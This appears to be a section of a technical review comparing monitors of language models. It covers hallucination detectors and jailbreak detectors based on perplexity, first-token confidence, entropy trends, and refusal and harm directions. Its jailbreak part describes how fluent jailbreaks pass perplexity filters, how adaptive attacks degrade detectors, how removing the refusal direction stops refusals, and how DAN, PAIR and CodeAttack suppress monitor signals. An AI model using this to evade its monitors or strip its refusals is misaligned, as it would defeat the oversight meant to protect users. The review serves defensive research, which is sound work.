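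On misconceptions, the learned directions had a much smaller lead than in Cho and colleagues' study. SAPLMA scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA, and P(True) scored 0.68. Llama-3.3-70B is larger than any model Cho and colleagues tested, and it may be better at judging its own answers. But results also differ between studies of the same model. For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 on TruthfulQA and Aiersilan reports 0.91, whereas SAPLMA scored only 0.66 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests. Aiersilan and Hussain and Kantarcioglu all used 4-bit weights, so reduced precision does not explain the lower score. This gap of up to 0.26 is larger than most differences between detectors within a study, so the exact size of the probes' advantage on misconceptions is uncertain.

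### How much of the score comes from wording

Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspected that many published detectors recognise how wrong answers are worded rather than whether they are false. To test this, they built a control that does not use the model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives less weight to common words, and takes the cosine between the lists for the false answer and the reference answer. A high AUROC for this control indicates that wording alone can separate the two groups of answers.

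The control's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector was flagged if its AUROC was within 0.05 of the control's. This is a useful screen, but a flag does not prove that a particular detector is flawed. The control uses the reference answer, which a monitor would not have in practice, and a detector could reach the same score for a different reason.

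A second experiment gives stronger evidence. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Most of its apparent ability on that benchmark disappeared without the supplied wording.

Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA that did worse than guessing on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached about 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues conclude that both datasets contain a signal for correctness and that its direction differs between them. But even GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, scored 0.98 on HaluEval after training on it, compared with 0.58 on the school science questions, and it is unlikely to know that many of the HaluEval answers. A simpler explanation is that the HaluEval probe learned to recognise wording, in which case there was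 no reason to expect the two directions to match.

The same concern applies to the entropy of the attention weights, a scalar that measures how widely a token spreads its attention. In Aiersilan's tests, first-layer entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant evidence when the supplied passage supports the answer. This is possible, but the first layer has done very little processing, and no version of the measure exceeded 0.77 on the other three question sets.

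Cho and colleagues controlled for some features of the wording on TruthfulQA. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and one tested on unseen paraphrases of the answers scored 0.93. Their results on misconceptions are therefore more credible than any results on HaluEval.

Wording also appears to account for part of DRIFT's 0.915 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the control as being at chance there (about 0.50), but it scored 0.77 in their main results, and the margin of 0.144 that they report for DRIFT matches the higher figure. DRIFT still clearly beats the control, so the learned direction appears to detect something beyond wording.

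### No clear winner on retrieved documents

RAGTruth is a collection of answers that a system wrote from retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 of them, including 153 that human experts had marked as containing hallucinations. The learned directions, DRIFT and SAPLMA, scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly below both P(True) at 0.55 and the average log-probability at 0.52. Even if all 500 answers were used for testing, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56, so all four results are consistent with guessing.

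One possible reason is that an answer based on documents can be long and mostly accurate, with an error in only a few words. DRIFT averages the activations over the whole answer, which would dilute a local signal, and SAPLMA reads only the last token, when the signal may be gone. The task is also different, because the monitor must detect a mismatch between the answer and the document, and an answer can be true even if it is unfaithful to the document.

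Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include two scores outside that range. A probe called PRISM scored 0.39, and a method based on activation variance scored 0.78. The variance method samples ten answers, measures how much each entry of the activation varies among them, and trains a linear probe on the variances. Its score is too high to be luck with this many answers. Unless the score is a mistake in the results, this method is the best on RAGTruth by a wide margin, and the conclusion that activations carry no usable signal there is wrong.

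The same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the ranking reverses there because confidently stated myths vary little from sample to sample. A learned monitor can therefore miss the same errors as semantic entropy if its inputs measure only disagreement between samples.

There are other inconsistencies, such as DRIFT's score on the medical questions, which is 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another. The broad pattern on HaluBench is more reliable because it held in all 12 models. DRIFT and SAPLMA each averaged 0.88 across the models, while a method that samples ten extra answers and checks them for contradictions averaged 0.56.

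### The first token of a short answer

The best result for scalars comes from questions that need only a short answer from memory. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measure confidence at a single point, the first token of the answer that carries content. They skip spaces, punctuation and phrases such as "Answer:", keep the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

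$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. The result is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. An entropy of 0.52, as in the earlier example with the answers A, B and C, gives $1 - 0.52/4.61 = 0.89$.

The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. This time the models wrote their own answers, so wording supplied by a benchmark could not help. The mean AUROC was 0.820, with 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. A method that sampled ten extra answers and grouped them by meaning averaged 0.793 and took about 11 times as much computation as generating the answer alone. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave 0.700.

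First-token confidence had the highest score in five of the six combinations of model and question set, although its lead over grouping by meaning was statistically significant in only three. Adding the sampling score to it raised the AUROC by 0.02 on average, so most of the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals is already in the first token's probabilities.

The choice of token probably matters. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, the log-probability averaged over the whole answer never scored above 0.56. In a short factual answer, the first content word usually determines what the answer will be, and the tokens after it may be nearly certain even if the answer is wrong. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.4 and the remaining four have 0.99 each, the average probability is 0.87. The two studies used different models and questions, so this may not be the whole explanation,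 but a poor result for one measure of confidence does not rule out another.

How well a detector works also depends on the kind of error. The models answered only 24% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 59% for TriviaQA. Most of the PopQA errors probably occurred because the model had not learned the answer, and in such cases it often has several plausible names to choose from. Confidence did best on PopQA, where these errors were probably most common. Gabriel and Wang do not expect confidence to catch false answers that the model gives with high probability, which is consistent with what *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* found using first-token probability.

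Gabriel and Wang did not test any activation probes, so we can't conclude from the 0.820 score that confidence beats a learned direction on these questions. But a probe should have to beat that score to justify collecting the labels needed to train it.

### When a wrong answer fits a pattern

Both kinds of monitor also miss some of the same errors. Wang and colleagues showed this with invented biographies in which surnames partly predicted birthplaces. They then looked for the same effect in existing models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, they counted how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Frequent overlap suggests that the model could have reached the answer by association.

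As overlap increased, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector became less accurate, including perplexity, entropy and linear probes. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing. However, overlap is only a stand-in for a misleading pattern, and an error involving closely related people or places may also be hard to detect simply because it is nearly right.

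Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why confidence fails. In their simplified model, the answer to each question is +1 or −1. For some questions a pattern predicts the answer 99% of the time, so the average answer there is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

or −0.98 where the pattern points the other way. For the rest, the answer is random. They consider a learner that reproduces every training example and still generalises well. As its training set grows, its output for a new question that fits the pattern approaches 0.98 or −0.98, and its output for any other new question approaches 0. The size of the output is the learner's confidence. Any threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts answers to questions that the learner has never seen, provided they fit the pattern.

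Confidence fails here because the learner has learned the pattern, which is what good training encourages. A learner could avoid this failure by memorising each example and ignoring the pattern, but it would not generalise. The proof covers only confidence, so the evidence against linear probes is still experimental.

### Choosing by type of question

First-token confidence is the sensible starting point for short questions where the main risk is that the model doesn't know the answer, since it needs no labels and no extra run of the model. For checking an answer that someone else has supplied, P(True) is a strong alternative on standard questions. A learned direction can match P(True) on those questions, but it gained at most 0.03 in Cho and colleagues' tests.

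Learned directions are worth using to detect common misconceptions and known facts that a prompt has led the model to confidently misstate. They beat confidence on misconceptions in all the studies, although their lead over P(True) ranges from 0.07 to 0.45. Operators should measure that lead on answers the model wrote itself, because a probe can succeed on supplied answers by picking up on their wording.

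For answers based on retrieved documents, neither P(True) nor a linear probe on the activations of a single answer has done reliably better than guessing. Both have done little better on errors that follow a strong pattern in the training text. Gabriel and Wang recommend external verification or human review where confident errors would be dangerous. Based on these results, an operator has little else to rely on in these two cases.

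## What activations add once confidence is accounted for

A probe that outperforms a confidence monitor may still be measuring confidence. The model computes its next-token probabilities from its activations, so a linear probe can learn to estimate how confident the next prediction will be. The probe can do better than the monitor by, for example, detecting uncertainty at the first word of an answer when the monitor averages over every word.

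An operator therefore can't determine what a probe would add to confidence by comparing their AUROCs. Suppose that confidence catches 60 of 100 errors and a probe catches 65. If the probe's 65 include all 60 that confidence catches, running both monitors catches 65. If only 30 errors are common to both, running both catches 95.

### Removing confidence from a correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after accounting for others. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used it to compare a probe's score with the model's loss at each token, $-\log q_t$. The calculation has four steps:

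1. Replace every score, loss and confidence value with its rank, so that only the order matters.
2. Predict the probe's ranks from the confidence ranks by linear regression, and keep the errors of that prediction.
3. Do the same for the ranks of the loss.
4. Correlate the two sets of errors.

If $C$ is a matrix with a column of ones and a column of ranks for each control, the part of a ranked variable $x$ that the controls cannot predict is

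$$r_{x|C} = x - C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}x$$

and the partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between $r_{s|C}$ for the probe's score $s$ and $r_{\ell|C}$ for the loss $\ell$. With one control $c$, this reduces to

$$\rho_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

For example, suppose two probes' scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and confidence has a correlation of −0.6 with the loss. If the first probe's score has a correlation of −0.7 with confidence, its partial correlation with the loss, controlling for confidence, is only 0.14. If the second probe's score has a correlation of −0.2 with confidence, its partial correlation is 0.48.

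### What remains in GPT-2 and Qwen

Carmichael used Wikipedia text and trained each linear probe to predict whether the loss at a token would be higher than the maximum probability and the norm suggested. The probe's correlation with the loss, under different controls, was:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
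| Maximum probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Maximum probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Maximum probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for maximum probability and norm removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average. The share ranged from 43.8% to 75.8%. GPT-2 had the lowest share, so it is the most favourable example.

Including entropy as a control would raise the average. In Qwen2.5-7B, the three controls together removed 84% of the correlation and left 0.103, which is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Even the 0.211 left in GPT-2 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in rank that the controls leave unexplained.

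With maximum probability and norm controlled for, the learned direction's correlation in GPT-2 was 0.282 and the norm's was −0.002. The norm's near-zero value is expected because the norm was one of the controls. Controlling for the norm alone left the probe's correlation at 0.514, so that correlation did not come from the norm. This fits the earlier finding that norm-only probes stay near chance.

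Carmichael also tested whether the final layer contains the same information by adding a small network, trained to predict the loss from that layer, as a control. In GPT-2, this roughly halved the remaining correlation, from 0.288 to 0.140. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remaining correlation was 0.137, higher than with the entropy control, so the network was probably a weak control.

### Models in which almost nothing remains

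With maximum probability and norm as controls, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093. Mistral 7B scored 0.313, even though it has the same number of layers and attention heads as Llama 3.1 8B and activations of the same length. The difference between these two must come from training or smaller design details.

The Pythia models can be compared more closely because they were all trained in nearly the same way. The three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored between 0.100 and 0.106, although one has 410 million parameters and the other two have 1.4 billion. The six with different numbers of layers or heads scored between 0.208 and 0.382. Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether training preserves the signal.

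Saved copies from earlier in training make this less certain. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.314 after 1,000 training steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. A 1-billion-parameter model with a different shape fell to 0.134 after 16,000 steps and finished at 0.246. With swings this large, the final score may depend partly on when training stopped.

A probe can also score low because it missed a signal that is there. When Carmichael trained a probe for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web pages, it scored −0.029 on such pages, while the probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on them. More flexible probes did not fix the low scores for Llama 3B or the two Pythia sizes, so a missed signal is less likely in those models but still possible.

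### One error in eight, and what chance would catch

Carmichael then applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to question answering, with no further training. The test covered three models and three question sets, on reading comprehension, medicine and common misconceptions. The probe and confidence each flagged 20% of the answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. In the other two, the figures were 6.6% and 4.1%.

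A monitor that flags answers at random would also catch some of the errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors, randomly flagging 20% of the answers catches a further

$$0.2 \times (1 - c)$$

of them on average. On GPT-2's ordinary text, this came to 13.0%, compared with 14.9% for the probe. Carmichael did not calculate it for question answering, but the formula shows that even the best result there, 13.4%, beats chance only if confidence caught more than a third of the errors. The one-in-eight figure may therefore owe little to the probe.

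### The same labels for every monitor

Carmichael worked alone, tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and measured loss on ordinary text rather than whether an answer was right. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, did use right and wrong answers. They trained the same kind of linear probe on 19 different inputs, using the same labelled answers each time. This removes an advantage that learned directions often have over entropy, which usually gets no labels. Averaged over five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven question sets, the AUROCs included:

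| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 |
| Attention weights and maximum probability | 0.820 |
| Final-layer activation at the last token | 0.819 |
| Attention weights | 0.812 |
| Entropy and two measures of how much layers differ | 0.756 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 |
| Entropy | 0.583 |
| Maximum probability | 0.572 |

The best activation probe beat entropy by 0.245, but a probe on the ten highest output probabilities closed about 70% of that gap. An operator with labels could therefore get most of the activation probe's advantage from the output by using several probabilities instead of a single number. The remaining 0.075 is the difference between two separate monitors. Srey and colleagues did not test how much a monitor would gain from combining activations with the output probabilities.

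A probe on all three scalars also scored higher (0.756) than entropy alone (0.583) or either measure of how much layers differ (0.515 and 0.529).

The advantage of activations shrank or reversed on new material. Srey and colleagues had three models write long answers, split these into single factual claims, and trained probes on 256 claims from biographies (entropy needed no training). They then tested the probes on more biographies and on eight other sets of claims, about subjects such as books, cities and films.

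| Model | Biographies, probe | Biographies, entropy | Other sets, probe | Other sets, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.669 | 0.620 | 0.682 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.741 | 0.691 | 0.594 | 0.606 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.756 | 0.562 | 0.662 |

In Llama, entropy performed best even on the biographies. The results for the other sets are less reliable because the language model that labelled those claims had no reference documents to check them against.

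### Adding activations to a strong monitor

The most direct test is to build the best possible monitor without activations, add them, and measure the change. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, call this change the conditional gain:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

Here $H$ is the activation and $S^*$ is a monitor that combines the question, the wording of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, activations added 0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Li and colleagues also gave the monitor the full text of Llama's responses, the gain from Llama's activations fell to 0.039.

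In the other task, the models had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or an attack method, and a nonexistent number counted as an error. Activations raised the score by only 0.002 in Qwen and 0.004 in Llama, partly because there was little room to improve. The same numbers could appear in the training and test sets, and a classifier given only the number already scored 0.983 in Qwen.

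A probe can also read a question's difficulty without detecting anything wrong in a particular answer. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On 599 puzzles, adding activations to a monitor based on length and confidence improved its performance by 0.095. When the monitor also included the question's length and the number of logical steps it required, the gain was 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098. On an earlier set of 680 puzzles, however, the gain was still 0.106 with those two measures included.

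Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This suggests the probe detects more than difficulty, but a language model trained to judge the same text did about as well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a similarly small advantage for activations over text, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.78 in a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in one with 8 billion. Combining activations with text improved on text alone.

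*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested two self-driving systems and found that activations added nothing measurable in either. LaneSegNet maps the lanes from camera images, and VAD plans the car's path. The monitor without activations used LaneSegNet's lane map or, for VAD, the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

| Failure | Activations only | Without activations | Both |
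|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes misplaced by over 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path over 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path over 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading wrong by over 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

For the lane map, the change was −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.008). Adding inputs without adding labelled examples can lower the score, as with Cho and colleagues' extra directions, so activations may contain useful information that this test misses.

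The planned path helps to define some of these failures, which favours the monitor that receives it. But that monitor did not receive the road boundary, and activations did not help there either. On a failure that combined large path errors with collisions, activations would have looked more informative if Advani and colleagues had compared them only with the path or only with the car's motion. Activations scored 0.844, the path with the driving command scored 0.815, and the motion with the command scored 0.753, but all the information outside the activations together scored 0.900.

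These outputs contain far more information than a single entropy value, so the driving results support monitoring outputs in detail more than they support scalar monitors. The results also come from systems that do not produce language.

### How large the gain is, and why it varies

For language models, activations probably add between almost nothing and 0.06 to the AUROC of a strong monitor. Kirin's gains are larger, at about 0.1, but they come from one small model with an unusual design and are relative to a simpler baseline.

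The gain varies by model, and a model's gain on one task does not predict its gain on another. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had almost no signal left in Carmichael's test. For the instruction-tuned version, entropy did better than a probe on biographies, but that version had the largest gain in the tests by Li and colleagues. Models differ in how much of their internal information reaches the output, and the part that matters depends on the task. Operators therefore have to measure the gain on the specific model and failure they are monitoring.

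A small average gain can also hide a large one on the errors that matter most here. Suppose that one error in ten is a confident one, on which the existing monitor has an AUROC of 0.5, and that adding activations raises this to 0.9 without changing anything else. The overall AUROC then rises by only

$$0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.04$$

which is within the range of the measured gains. Carmichael did look at confident errors separately, on TruthfulQA, and found AUROCs of only 0.499 to 0.568 in three models. But those probes had learned from the loss on Wikipedia text. Cho and colleagues' probes, which had learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, did far better on the set as a whole. Access to activations seems to help with confident errors mainly when the probe has learned from examples of the same kind of error.

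## Jailbreak detectors: perplexity, confidence and directions for harm

A monitor can sometimes detect a jailbreak from the prompt, before the model answers. Perplexity, the oldest scalar monitor for jailbreaks, detects those that contain strings no person would normally write, but misses those written as fluent text that reads like an ordinary request.

### Perplexity and fluent text

According to earlier measurements cited by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, nearly 90% of the unusual strings from one well-known attack have a perplexity above 1,000. A short string can still disappear in a long prompt. If 80 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and the next 20 tokens have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt comes to

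$$20^{0.8} \times 1000^{0.2} \approx 44$$

A filter can avoid this by scoring a short window of tokens at a time.

A perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreak prompts because each word is reasonably likely after the words before it, and perplexity does not measure the harm in what the prompt asks for. Pratap and colleagues tested such a filter, with a window of ten tokens, using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They scored the resulting 600 conversations at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. Since each conversation appears five times, this amounts to about 69 successes per threshold, roughly nine in ten of them in Granite 4.1 and Phi-4.

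A perplexity detector was certain to miss some attacks, because Pratap and colleagues defined the attacks they wanted to study partly by their ordinary perplexity. They also argue that lowering the threshold would not help, since these prompts have lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt.

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared the perplexity of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. On one collection of fluent jailbreaks, perplexity's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53 in six models, which is about chance. On another, whose prompts share a fixed and predictable format, the AUROC was between 0.01 and 0.03, so nearly every jailbreak had a lower perplexity than nearly every harmless prompt. An operator could catch that collection by flagging low perplexity instead, but the same rule would miss the unusual strings, whose perplexity is high.

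### Confidence in the first word of the reply

Chen and colleagues' own detector uses the maximum probability of the reply's first token. They expected this probability to drop under a jailbreak, either because the prompt sets the model's safety training against its training to follow instructions or because the prompt is unlike anything the safety training covered. If a model gives substantial probability to both a word that opens a refusal and a word that opens an answer, neither can have a probability close to 1, so the conflict is visible in the output.

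These are the AUROCs for one collection of readable jailbreaks:

| Model | Perplexity | First-token confidence | Confidence with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

Confidence followed the expected pattern in the Llama2 models. In the Vicuna models, however, confidence in the first token was higher under the same kind of attack than on harmless prompts, so internal conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

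The last column shows results with a short sentence added before the prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a good assistant. The added sentence raised confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks, perhaps because a jailbreak draws attention away from it. In Vicuna-7B, this difference reversed the ranking.

Both confidence columns also use temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. Chen and colleagues give an example with two sets of logits, (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 8). At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first set now has the higher confidence. Confidence depends on how the probability is spread over the other tokens, and the temperature sets how much that spread matters. The detector needs hardly any extra computation, but it does need some labels,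 because Chen and colleagues chose the temperature using labelled prompts.

The detector is also vulnerable to attacks designed to account for it. One such attack on Vicuna-7B lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.48. When attacks prepared the same way against other models were tried on Vicuna-7B, the AUROC was about 0.9.

### Entropy trends and the problem of sign

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for uncertainty earlier in the computation. They multiplied activations from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, to get the next-token probabilities the model would give if it stopped there. This gave them an entropy $H_t$ at each token of the prompt. Their best score was the share of steps on which entropy fell:

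$$m = \frac{\text{number of steps with } H_{t+1} < H_t}{\text{number of steps}}$$

This score, measured about 69% of the way through the layers, had an average AUROC of 0.941 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B across six pairings of harmful and harmless prompt collections. The order of the entropies mattered more than their level. On one pairing in Llama, the average entropy of the whole prompt had an AUROC of only 0.67, while the share of falling steps had 0.97.

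The trend was reversed in Gemma-7B, where entropy rose more often on harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.759 only when they counted rising steps instead.

A fixed threshold fails after such a reversal. Suppose that in one model, entropy falls on 60% of steps for harmful prompts and 50% for harmless ones, so an operator flags any prompt above 55%. In a second model, entropy falls on 40% of steps for harmful prompts and 50% for harmless ones. The old threshold now flags almost nothing, and lowering it to 45% flags the harmless prompts and passes the harmful ones. The operator needs labelled prompts from the second model to learn which side of the threshold to flag. A few dozen are usually enough when the AUROC is far from 0.5. However, Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further training can change the sign, so the operator has to repeat the check after every update.

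The sign can change even within one model. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests, the AUROC fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful.

The experiment also provides little evidence about conflict. The prompts were harmful requests, and nobody checked whether they led to harmful answers. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so they probably had little tendency to refuse and therefore little conflict over harmful requests.

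### From one refusal direction to several

Research on directions began with refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one difference-of-means direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For a while, many researchers treated a prompt's score along this direction as a measure of how strongly the model represented the prompt as harmful.

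Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction, grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

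In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues checked that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things by following harmless instructions with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the reply at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. For some of the paper's jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harm signal stayed strong.

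Refusal itself may also need more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations forms a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, although in the smaller models many directions inside the larger cones worked poorly.

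A monitor that reads only one edge of a cone can miss a refusal signal entirely. For example, a signal of length 10 along $b_2$ scores zero along $b_1$. A direction through the middle of the cone always picks up part of the signal, because the weights are never negative. With five dimensions, it picks up at least $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of the length of any signal in the cone. A subspace monitor, which measures the length of the activation's projection onto all five dimensions, picks up the whole signal but also any unrelated content in that subspace.

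Perpendicular directions can also influence each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, activations in later layers aligned less with another refusal direction perpendicular to the first. A monitor on one direction might therefore register a change that began along another. All this evidence comes from interventions, which show what can cause a refusal but not which of these directions the model uses on ordinary prompts.

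### When a model recognises harm and complies

Let $H$ be the score along the harmfulness direction and $R$ the score along the refusal direction, simplified to 0 or 1.

| Case | $H$ | $R$ | $H - R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful request, refused | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, recognised but answered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless request, refused | 0 | 1 | −1 |

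A monitor that reads only $H$ gives a harmful request the same score whether the model refuses or complies, and reading only $R$ cannot distinguish a successful jailbreak from a harmless question. The difference $H - R$, which requires both coordinates, separates successful jailbreaks from both refused harmful requests and harmless questions. After the model has replied, an operator can check the reply for a refusal instead of measuring $R$, since refusals are easy to recognise. Reading $R$ from the activations matters when the monitor has to act before the model replies.

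Real jailbreaks fall into more than one row of this table. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B for successful jailbreaks from the published attacks DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack. DAN prompts kept the harm signal and lost the refusal signal, as in the third row. PAIR prompts had a negative harm score but an active refusal signal. CodeAttack prompts suppressed both signals and lay close to harmless prompts.

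A threshold on $H - R$ would therefore catch DAN, but it would rank PAIR below ordinary traffic. Flagging large differences of either sign would catch PAIR too, but it would also flag harmless requests that the model is about to refuse. No rule on these two coordinates would reliably separate CodeAttack from harmless prompts. Oddly, the model complied with PAIR even though the refusal signal was active, so a strong score along the refusal direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

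The choice of layer also matters. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, where they took these measurements. At layer 12, measuring both directions would give a monitor largely redundant information.

They then built a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. During the reply, DAN and PAIR prompts looked like other harmful cases on both coordinates, and CodeAttack's signal was weaker but still distinct from that of harmless replies. This suggests that a monitor could catch attacks during the reply that it missed in the prompt. The comparison favors the monitor, though, because it measures each attack at the token where its signal peaks. By then, an ordinary text classifier could also read part of the reply.

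Chua and colleagues used the directions to train models rather than to detect jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B so that harmful content activates harm and refusal together, which cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of what it had been. A model trained this way should produce fewer conflicts for a monitor to find.

The harm coordinate may measure harmfulness less well than its name suggests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction was enough to explain the harm scores in 71 of them. Zhao et al. and Chua et al. both read harmfulness at that token, so some of what they measured could be the word or punctuation mark that happened to end the request.

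### Harmful intent in 12 models

Punctuation could have confounded another test. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that every prompt in one widely used collection of harmful prompts ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts did. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before fitting any directions.

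The study covered base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of four small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Abliterated models have had the refusal direction removed. For each of the 12 models, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it on 670 harmful and 750 harmless ones, including prompts from collections not used in the fitting. Llorente-Saguer also ran four existing safety classifiers on the same test prompts.

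| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Direction fitted to maximise AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard, a probe on activations | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

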